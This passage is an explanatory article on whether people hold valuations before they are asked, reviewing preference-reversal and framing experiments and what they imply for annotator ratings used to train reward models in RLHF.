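# Constructed preferences and whether people have valuations of unprecedented outcomes before they are asked

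## What it means for a valuation to exist before anyone asks

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists began to develop the idea around 1970, after experiments in which people's answers about what they wanted changed depending on how the researcher asked. Economists had generally assumed that people face a decision with preferences that are already complete (of any two options they prefer one, or are indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Koriat (2013) describes construction as the dominant view in much of the research on preferences.

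The dispute now matters in practice because AI companies train their systems partly on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Suppose an annotator, a person paid to judge AI outputs, is given a letter that a chatbot has written to a dead woman's son, using her old emails to imitate her voice. The annotator has never read such a letter or wondered whether anyone should write one. After half a minute, the annotator gives it a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

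The annotator might have already held the value behind that 5 and only had to consult it. Or they might have reached it in that half minute from older convictions about grief and honesty. Or the 5 might be almost entirely a product of how the form posed the question. If the annotator had instead been asked to choose between this letter and a plain note of condolence, they might have expressed the opposite opinion, and perhaps no fact about them makes either opinion the true one.

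### Ways of asking

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or reveal a valuation. For example, a grocer elicits a valuation by asking a customer what she would pay for a jar of honey. The response mode is the form her answer must take, such as a price, a rating out of ten, or a choice between the honey and a jar of jam.

Theories of rational choice assume that people's preferences don't depend on how they are asked or how the options are described. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference, so a customer who chooses honey over jam should also put a higher price on the honey. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same preference, so a yogurt should be no more appealing when labeled "90 percent fat-free" than when labeled "10 percent fat". Slovic points out in *The Construction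 of Preference* (1995) that without both kinds of invariance, no one can represent a person's preferences as maximizing a single quantity, which economists call utility.

Weighing shows why people would expect invariance to hold. One can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and the order comes out the same. Choosing is like using the balance, and pricing and rating are like using the scale. With preferences, though, the two methods often give different orders. Slovic recounts an experiment on two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent of people took the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programs equally attractive. Each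 number implies a choice. Someone who thinks the program that saves more lives would match its rival at a cost of $40 million, for example, should reject it if it actually costs $55 million. Only 4 percent of the choices inferred this way favored the program that saved more lives.

According to Slovic, people who are asked to choose tend to go by the most important attribute, because that is easy to do and to justify, while people who are asked to fill in a number have to trade off lives against money. Both are reasonable ways to think about road safety, so it is hard to dismiss one set of answers as a mistake and keep the other as the public's real view.

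### New in what way

An unprecedented outcome is a kind of outcome the person has never encountered, so they have no remembered valuation of it. But people can lack a remembered valuation for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

The outcome may be new only to the person rating it. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe an expectant father shopping for his first baby stroller. He notices that some strollers are heavier than others, but he can't tell whether weight is good because it makes a stroller stable or bad because it makes it hard to steer, let alone how much it should count. A mother buying her second stroller knows that she wants a light one. The father can learn what he wants by borrowing a stroller for a week or asking her.

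Other outcomes are new combinations of familiar features. Our annotator has feelings about letters, bereavement and imitation, but adding up those feelings may give the wrong answer for the letter from the dead woman, because a warm tone and a close likeness, both merits in an ordinary letter, may together make this one disturbing.

The hardest case is an outcome so new that the rater lacks concepts for it. A clerk in 1850 who was given a description of a social network could have named a figure for its worth, but that figure could hardly have reflected what people now care about in social networks. This resembles what economists call an unforeseen contingency, a possibility that a person does not think of when deciding, rather than one they judge to have zero probability. The economists' irrelevance theorem gives conditions under which people can write good contracts without being able to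 describe such possibilities, but they must be able to foresee the payoffs, which is hard for someone who lacks the concepts to value the outcome.

### Stored, derived, or made while answering

In a 1990 article that Slovic quotes at the start of his own, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On the matching view, values are like body temperature, a real quantity that people report as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which matches the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which matches the view that people commonly construct their values when asked about them. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favored this third view.

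Two of the umpires, then, believe in stored values and differ only over how accurately people read them. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein that first appeared in 1980, calls this belief an article of faith among students of value and choice. If it is right, elicitation methods are neutral tools, and careful questioning reveals values people already hold. The belief is sensible for some goods. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) arranges goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through appliances, cars and homes to clean air and endangered species, which nobody buys. A shopper can base a price for bread on hundreds of earlier purchases but has no comparable experience to use in pricing a species.

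On another view, which none of the umpires holds, people carry a few basic values and derive the rest when someone asks. Fischhoff raised the issue in the title of a 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) starts from the observation that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations. They have to infer specific preferences from more basic values, and they look for cues in surroundings that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) breaks any evaluation into four elements: someone specifies the question, and the respondent then understands its terms, works out a specific value from general ones, and expresses that value in public form. The annotator's 5 could go wrong at any of these points. A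 person with clear convictions about grief may misread "quality" on the form, or may reach a firm verdict and not know whether it amounts to a 5 or a 3.

Gregory and colleagues report an older study that shows how a valuation can be present in part. In 1979, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how many times more or less serious a single death was to society than a standard loss, for each of 34 causes of death. The standard was a loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had held dollar values for these deaths, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost identical. A death from alcohol, for example, averaged 0.91 times the million-dollar loss and 0.89 times the ten-thousand-dollar loss. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94, so the ordering of deaths was stable even though the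 implied dollar values differed about a hundredfold. Gregory and colleagues conclude that people reliably held some deaths to be more serious than others but had no monetary figure in mind, though they allow that there may be other explanations. One possibility is that respondents ignored the standard and used the multiplier as an ordinary rating scale.

People's basic values may be less basic than they seem. Some people say that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people who held such absolute values to think of counterexamples, and this alone had some effect on the values they professed.

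The constructive view goes further, and on Slovic's account people have no "master list" from which to read their preferences. Depending on the task, they start from a salient number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or bring in new considerations to support one option. He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He says that people "often" construct their preferences, which allows for settled valuations of familiar goods such as bread. The mathematical psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, was more radical and suggested that people may have nothing to maximize, because their goals are many and incommensurable. Gregory and colleagues want survey designers to stop seeing themselves as archaeologists uncovering an expression of value and to work as architects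 building a defensible one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code" for this work in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*.

Derivation and construction are easy to confuse because in both cases the person does some work after hearing the question, but in derivation the answer is already settled. Few people have memorized the product of 37 and 46, yet it was 1,702 before anyone asked, and two people who work it out by different routes will agree. Similarly, if a person's basic values and the facts together determine what the letter from the dead woman is worth to them, then a valuation existed beforehand in the sense that matters, even though nobody had computed it. If those values leave open how much honesty should count against comfort, the person may take the weights from the question itself, and would take different weights from a different question.

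### From ratings to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such answers to train language models. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Annotators compare two responses from a language model and say which they prefer (in some versions they rate a single response). Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments and score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score as high as possible.

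The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Inverting the formula gives the gap from the choices. If annotators prefer A at a rate p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 75 percent means odds of three to one, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

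Any steady rate above 0 and below 100 percent has a reward gap that reproduces it exactly, whatever produced the rate. Suppose that 100 annotators compare A with B and 75 pick A. They may all have settled tastes, with 75 preferring A and 25 preferring B. Each may lean mildly towards A and pick it three times in four. Fifty may firmly prefer A while the other 50 have no opinion and split evenly by chance. Or none may have any view of the content, and 75 pick A because it is longer. In every case the likelihood of the record is σ(d)^75 × (1 − σ(d))^25, where d is the gap. It is greatest when σ(d) = 0.75, so the reward model learns the same gap, 1.10, each time.

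With three or more outputs, the formula can fail to fit the data, because the gaps between scores have to add up. If annotators prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 75 percent of the time, A should score 2.20 points above C and be preferred to it 90 percent of the time. Data in which annotators usually preferred C to A would not fit. But a good fit could come from a shared habit of rewarding length as well as from a shared value, so it is weak evidence that the annotators valued anything before they were asked.

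Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice rate of 75 percent can be a real though weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that models of this family do not distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, which is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the matter, or from variation that depends on wording or the order of presentation, which a reward model should not learn. They think the usual assumptions are reasonable where annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort those views, as may well happen when one response is plainly better. They doubt these assumptions for value-laden and unfamiliar material.

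### How to test for a valuation

Researchers cannot tell from the choice rate alone whether people had a valuation before they were asked, so they change something that should affect the answer, or something that should not, and check whether the answer changes.

- Ask again. The same person gets the same question some weeks later.
- Reword. The options stay the same and the description changes, which tests description invariance.
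- Change the response mode. People who chose now set prices or give ratings, which tests procedure invariance.
- Change the quantity. In a scope test the researcher offers more of the good and checks whether the stated value rises.
- Add experience. People try the thing, and the researcher sees whether their answers settle down.

A failed test is limited evidence against a prior valuation. People with weak preferences can fail by chance. Someone who truly leans towards A, and picks it three times in four, will contradict their own earlier choice 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (1999) that respondents who misunderstand or mistrust a proposed transaction may evaluate a different offer from the one intended. Two wordings that look equivalent to the researcher then describe different offers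 to the respondent, who can have a valuation of each. The study of deaths adds another reason, since a person may hold a firm ordering and fail only when made to state it in dollars. People who answer differently a month later may also have changed their minds.

Passing a consistency test is also ambiguous. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, but will always answer the wrong question. People can also make up an answer when first asked, then remember and repeat it.

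The test of added experience is the hardest to interpret. Hoeffler and Ariely ran it on 84 students, using unpleasant noises similar to an emergency broadcast alert because nobody would already have preferences among them. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the student's pay. Some students began by only reading descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and some chose between pairs. These choices were either easy, with one noise plainly the worse deal, or hard, with real trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, listening to each one they chose, and finally divided 100 points among the noises to show how much they liked each. Among students who had begun by listening without choosing, the share of choices that contradicted these final ratings fell from 0.35 in the first nine choices to 0.21 in the last nine.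 The share fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices.

The students may have been discovering dislikes they already had, as in the economist Charles Plott's account of "discovered" preferences, or they may have been developing a taste because of the session. Some of the convergence may be a recency effect, since they made their last choices just before the ratings. Asking the students how sure they were would not have settled the question. Those who began with easy pairs expressed stronger preferences than those who began with hard ones, but Hoeffler and Ariely judged the preferences of the easy-pair group to be less stable.

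## Gamblers who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, found that many people rank bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they set prices. Small bets are among the easiest things to value, because the odds and prizes are in plain view and everyone is familiar with winning an amount of money like $4. If people have valuations of anything beyond everyday purchases, they should have them for these bets.

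### Three experiments with paired bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 people in all. They paired bets that had the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. Each pair contained a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a large win. A typical pair looked like this:

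- Safe bet: a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1 (expected value $3.95).
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2 (expected value $3.94).

Their earlier work suggested that people go mainly by the probabilities when they choose between bets and mainly by the payoffs when they price them. They therefore predicted that people would often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. This is a preference reversal, in which people rank A above B when asked to respond in one way and B above A when asked to respond in another. The researchers did not predict the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, and thought it hard to justify under any theory.

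The largest experiment used 173 male undergraduates and imaginary stakes. The students chose between the bets in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 made the predicted reversal every time they had chosen the safe bet, and 144 never made the opposite one. The students were not indifferent when they chose. On a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, and the preferences they later reversed were as strong as the ones they kept.

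Another 74 students saw 49 pairs and named the most they would pay to play each bet. People ask more when selling a bet than they offer when buying it, and the average price of long shots fell from $3.56 above expected value among the sellers to 4 cents below it among the buyers. Reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 students in the analysis still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the other kind. Under utility theory, some reversals can occur with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what one stands to win and lose, but none can occur with selling prices. The theory is therefore hard to reconcile with the higher rate of reversals among sellers.

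Across the 49 pairs, students' choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference did not affect which bet they priced higher. The ratio of the two prizes correlated with the number of students who priced the long shot higher (0.55) but not with the number who chose the safe bet (−0.03).

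In the last experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to make careless answers unlikely. They trained 14 students one at a time, paid them their winnings, and asked for each choice and each price three times, reminding them of their earlier answers before the final one. To get honest prices, they used a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak had published in 1964. The student names the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and a spin of a roulette wheel then sets an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells for the offer; otherwise he plays the bet. He gains nothing by exaggerating, because his price decides only whether he sells, not how much he receives. If a bet is worth 400 points to him and he asks for 500, an offer of 450 will leave him playing the bet when he would rather have sold it. Even so, six of the 14 students made the predicted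 reversal at every opportunity, and five more made it sometimes.

Random slips could not easily explain these results. Suppose a person truly favors the safe bet with probability p, and misreports their preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. A predicted reversal then happens when they favor the safe bet and slip only in pricing, or favor the long shot and slip only in choosing:

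P(predicted reversal) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

P(opposite reversal) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

When Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted this model to their data, they got values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.32. No probability can produce these, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. It comes closest when p is one half, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever r and s are. In the largest experiment, the reversals they had predicted made up 42.5 percent of all responses and the opposite ones 3.1 percent. But the model assumes that people make mistakes equally often whichever bet they favor, and later critics dropped that assumption.

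Lichtenstein and Slovic think a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A long shot needs a large adjustment and a safe bet hardly any, so the long shot ends up overpriced. A person choosing between the two bets has no such starting point. One student said his assessment of a long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

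### The same bets in a Las Vegas casino

Students playing for a few dollars may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took their experiment to a casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a game they set up on the balcony of the Four Queens in downtown Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players bought 250 chips with their own money and chose how much each chip was worth. In ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven were Las Vegas dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. Most played for 5 or 10 cents a chip. The biggest winner left with $83.50 and the biggest loser was down $82.75.

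| Experiment | Prices | Of choices of the safe bet, share with the long shot priced higher | Of choices of the long shot, share with the safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary stakes | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 74 students, imaginary stakes | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real stakes | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, own money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The casino figures in the table are for bets with a positive expected value. Players also chose between and priced mirror images of these bets, which lost money on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people pricing these losing bets to start from the large possible loss and adjust too little, so that they would choose the long shot but pay more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet. Players did this in 76 percent of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, and made the opposite reversal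 in 20 percent of the cases where they had chosen the other bet. This result counts against the idea that people named high prices just because they liked to play, since a taste for playing would have had the opposite effect. However, it rests on only about two-thirds of the data, because Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded the many pairs in which players thought one bet worth having and the other worth paying to avoid.

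### One student and the money pump

After the experiment with 14 students, Lichtenstein interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how their answers could cost them points, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic made a transcript of one of the refusals available. The student had considered these two bets:

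- Bet A: 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, and otherwise lose 150.
- Bet B: 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, and otherwise lose 100.

Bet A has an expected value of (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385 points. Bet B has an expected value of (35 × 400 − 100) / 36, or about 386. The student chose B all three times. He priced B at 400 points each time, and A at 500, then 650, then 550.

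Lichtenstein then took him through what economists call a money pump, a series of trades in which someone accepts each step and ends up poorer:

1. She sells him A for 550 points, which he has said it is worth.
2. He would rather play B than A, so he trades A for B.
3. She buys B from him for 400 points, which he has said it is worth.

He now has no bet, as at the start, and has 150 fewer points. Over ten rounds he would lose 1,500 points. In the interview, Lichtenstein paid him 401 points for B, so he lost 149. He said "I'm losing money" before the first round was over.

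He understood the point but did not want to change any of his answers. B could never pay more than 400, so he had no reason to ask for more. To escape the pump by repricing A, he would have had to lower its price to 399, and he did not think that was what A was worth to him. He also would not have been happier playing A than B.

A weakness of the pump is that the first trade requires him to buy A for 550, the lowest price at which he would sell it. People are often unwilling to do that, though he agreed that it would be reasonable. He could also have stopped trading as soon as he noticed his losses, as most people would. So the pump shows that his three answers are inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong. The changes made by the students who gave in don't show which of their answers were wrong either, because an experimenter pressed them to be consistent and several different changes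 would have satisfied her.

### Two economists set out to discredit the finding

In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, published *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They wrote that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed 13 theories and objections that might account for the reversals. The students might have lacked a financial reason to think, valued bets differently as they grew richer during the session, or been indifferent and picked at random. They might have been confused, or asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining. They might also have suspected the experimenters of deceiving them because the experimenters were psychologists.

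Grether and Plott paid some students a flat fee and let others play for real money. They paid the second group for only one answer, drawn at random, so that nobody's winnings could build up during the session. They also let students say they were indifferent. In a further experiment, they asked some students what sum of money was worth exactly as much as the bet, without mentioning selling. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that the two economists had thought stronger incentives and stricter controls would remove or greatly weaken the effect. Instead, students on a flat fee priced the long shot higher in 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, and students playing for real money did so in 70 percent. The rate of the opposite reversal was between 10 and 15 percent in both groups.

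Some economists then blamed the pricing procedure. Because a random offer decides whether the person sells or plays the bet, naming a price means entering a larger lottery that contains the bet. Someone with stable but unconventional attitudes to such compound lotteries might sensibly name a price that differs from what the bet is worth to them. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided this problem by telling participants that they would play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so that only the order of the prices mattered. Collins and James note in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) that the reversals persisted after this change too.

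### Where the inconsistency comes from

A preference reversal need not involve any error in pricing. A person might prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. These preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a circle, but the person could hold them firmly and report them accurately by pricing the long shot above $5 and the safe bet below it. Regret theory, proposed in 1982 by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and separately by the decision theorist David Bell, allows such preferences. In this theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option, and they give extra weight to large differences.

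Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell intransitive preferences from bad pricing. They fixed a sum of cash in advance and looked at people who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot but priced the safe bet below that sum and the long shot above it. They checked how these people chose between the cash and each bet.

| Cash or long shot? | Cash or safe bet? | What produced the reversal | Share of cases |
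|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Intransitive preferences | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot priced too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet priced too low | 6% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

In the most common case, someone says the long shot is worth more than an amount such as $5, then takes the $5 instead. On these figures, about nine in ten reversals came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, a failure of procedure invariance.

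Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about this diagnosis. A single preset sum can miss a person's intransitive preferences, which may appear around $7 but not around $5. A payment scheme that uses only the order of the prices also gives people no reason to get the amounts right, so those amounts are weak evidence that a price is too high. In their own experiments, described below, they avoid both problems and still find little intransitivity.

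Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to attributes that come in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar prize counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. The researchers found a similar pattern with payments that involved no gambling. People tended to choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one years later, but put a higher price on the later one.

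If the units matter, asking people to answer in probabilities should reduce the reversals. Collins and James tested this with 60 people and bets that paid $12 or $40. In the usual task, people received a bet and named the amount of cash they would trade it for. In the mirror task, they received cash and named the chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange. The usual reversal occurred in 45 percent of possible cases when people answered in money and in 17 percent when they answered in probabilities. The opposite reversal rose from under 3 percent to 10 percent.

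The version with better agreement also produced more mistakes. In each version, Collins and James included two questions with one right answer, such as what chance of winning $12 is as good as having $12 in hand (100 percent). Ignoring errors of a cent or a percentage point, 30 percent of people got both wrong when answering in probabilities, compared with 17 percent when answering in money. Collins and James conclude that two procedures can agree because they distort answers in similar ways. Agreement between ratings and choices could therefore come from a shared bias.

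### Could random choice explain it?

People often give different answers to the same question an hour apart. There are good reasons to think this variation affects the two bets differently, though Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed it affects them equally. A bet that might pay $16 leaves much more room for error about its worth, mostly on the high side, than a bet that pays at most $4. A person with stable preferences could therefore still produce more reversals of one kind than of the other.

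In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people are each, on average, indifferent between the safe bet and the long shot, and value both at the same sum. They then choose between each bet and a somewhat larger sum of cash. They are fairly sure what the safe bet is worth, so they prefer it to the cash only 7 percent of the time. They are less sure about the long shot and prefer it 27 percent of the time. If their choices are independent, the chance that someone takes the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6 percent. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6 percent. A researcher would see 12 or 13 people in the first cycle and two or three in the second, and might mistake the imbalance for systematic irrationality.

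Collins and James tested a model of this kind, by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy. As in the Bradley–Terry model, people are more likely to pick the better option the further apart the options are in value. Fitted to each person's answers, the model did well when people answered in probabilities. It predicted rates of 23 percent for the usual reversals and 10 percent for the opposite ones, and the actual rates were 17 and 10 percent. It failed when people answered in money, predicting about 20 percent for each kind when the actual rates were 45 and 3 percent. Random choice can therefore account for the reversals that remain once the units match, but not for most of the reversals with money prices that made the phenomenon famous.

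Collins and James also used the model to estimate each person's risk aversion separately for each way of asking. The estimates were uncorrelated, so a person who looked cautious when choosing was no more likely than anyone else to look cautious when pricing. But people who answered erratically in one task tended to do so in another. These estimates depend on the model and come from only 60 people, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if each person had a fixed attitude to risk and the procedure only added noise.

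Loomes and Pogrebna studied the question with far more repetition and fewer assumptions. In their main experiment, 184 people faced a safe bet with an 80 percent chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25 percent chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times for each sum, and Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to work out the sum at which the person would switch from the bet to the cash. The same people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider that always started at zero. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of prices, buying or selling, and mixed the choices and valuations together to give people every chance to be consistent.

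When they inferred values from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they instead used the middle of each person's direct valuations, 118 people reversed, 117 of them in the usual direction. Of these, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. Taking the middle of several answers should have removed most of the random variation, so it cannot be the main cause of the reversals.

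The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when measured by choices and £18.32 when measured by the slider. For the safe bet, it was £8.18 by choices and £8.87 by the slider. Tversky and his colleagues had found that people sometimes price safe bets too low, but here the average values of both bets were higher with the slider.

Direct valuations and choices each produced an orderly set of answers, but the two sets were only weakly related. People who directly gave a high value to one long shot also tended to give a high value to another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's direct valuation of the long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was just 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline for calling a valuation high or low, because most theories of decision are about choices, but they say they are agnostic about which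 answers show people's "true" preferences.

Their result can be read as evidence for stored values. People's choices were largely consistent with one another, so perhaps choosing reveals a real ranking and pricing distorts it. That may be right for these bets, but it would be easier to accept if the slider answers had been erratic, as one would expect from a noisy reading of the same ranking. And the student in the interview thought that both his choice and his price for A were correct.

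### Discovering a preference through practice

Plott accepted the reversals that he and Grether had found, but not the conclusion that people have no stable preferences. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), he conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but argued that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much in explaining markets and designing institutions. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has coherent preferences but does not automatically know how to act on them. According to this hypothesis, people's answers to an unfamiliar task are open to all sorts of bias, but with practice, feedback and a sufficient incentive, they work out what they want and their choices come to reflect the preferences they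 already had.

The hypothesis would explain much of the evidence. Most people in these experiments had never priced a gamble, and no one corrected them when they priced one badly. Their first attempts may therefore be poor evidence of whether they can price gambles consistently. Incentives alone, which Grether and Plott had tried, might do little for someone who doesn't yet understand the task.

Experiments with markets partly support this. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) found that reversals subsided when an experimenter traded against people's inconsistent answers, so that the money pump cost them real money. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in a second-price auction, where the second-best bid sets the price and people do best to bid what the bet is worth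 to them. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the usual reversals no longer outnumbered the opposite ones.

What people learn in such markets is less clear. People lose money to a money pump only if their choices and prices are inconsistent. Someone who prices A at 550 and B at 400, but prefers B, can stop the losses by lowering the price of A to 400 or less or by switching to A. Either change works, so stopping the losses isn't evidence that the person has found a preference they already had. The auction provides better evidence because it doesn't single out inconsistent bidders. But bidders also see how others value the bet, and they may move towards the going price without learning anything about themselves.

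Cox and Grether also had people repeat the pricing task individually, using the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The first-round results were much like those of the auction, but by the fifth round the two differed. Plott could answer that people learn less from pricing alone and that these participants would eventually have become consistent. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants could not have learned much from results either, because they played out at most one decision for money, after answering every question. The casino players watched the wheel spin after each bet for hours and still reversed, though they priced each bet only once.

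### Practice for an outcome met only once

Bets are unusually easy to practice on. An experimenter can repeat the same bet as often as they like, the result arrives in seconds, and everyone agrees that more money is better than less. The annotator rating the letter from the dead woman has none of these advantages. The annotator can't read the letter for the first time again, will never learn how it affected the woman's son, and loses nothing by giving it a 5 when it should have been a 2.

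Practice on similar things may help. Hoeffler and Ariely's students heard new noises on every trial and most still developed stable preferences, so experience with a kind of thing can carry over to a new example of it. An annotator who had read many such letters and talked to the people who received them might learn what matters in them. This works if the features of the new letter matter in the same way as those of the old ones. It helps least when an outcome is unprecedented because its features combine in a new way, or because the annotator has no concept for what is important about it.

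Practice at giving ratings is easier to arrange, but it might only make people's ratings consistent with each other, not with their choices. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people's slider valuations were very consistent from one long shot to the next but still contradicted their choices. An annotator could likewise learn to rate consistently even though the ratings are a poor guide to which outcome they would choose.

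A defender of discovered preferences can still hold that the annotator has a preference about the letter, the one they would reach after enough of the right experience. To test this, researchers could give two groups different kinds of experience and see whether they end up with the same preferences. For gambles, five rounds of an auction and five rounds of solitary pricing did not produce the same preferences, though perhaps many more rounds would have. Until someone specifies which experience counts and how much of it is needed, "what the annotator would prefer after practice" may have more than one answer. And if the decision about the letter has to be made before the annotator gets that practice, it must rely on an untrained answer to an unfamiliar question, which is the kind of answer Plott himself expects to be biased.

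## One disease outbreak described as lives saved or lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reversed the majority preference between two health programs by changing only how they described the programs' results. The gamblers had ranked two bets differently when they priced them than when they chose between them. Here everyone chose and only the description varied, so the experiment tested description invariance.

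Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia filled in short questionnaires in class. They imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease from Asia that was expected to kill 600 people, and they chose between two programs to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programs' results in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

| Group | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
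|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | "200 people will be saved" | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 72% |
| 155 students | "400 people will die" | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die | 22% |

Taken at face value, both versions describe the same gamble and the same sure program, which leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead. No student saw both versions, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72 − 22 = 50 percent) would have taken the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

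### Where people start counting

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a shift in reference point, the outcome a person treats as neutral when counting gains and losses. Readers told how many people will be "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those told how many will "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each victim as a loss.

Their prospect theory adds that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of a number of lives grows with its square root:

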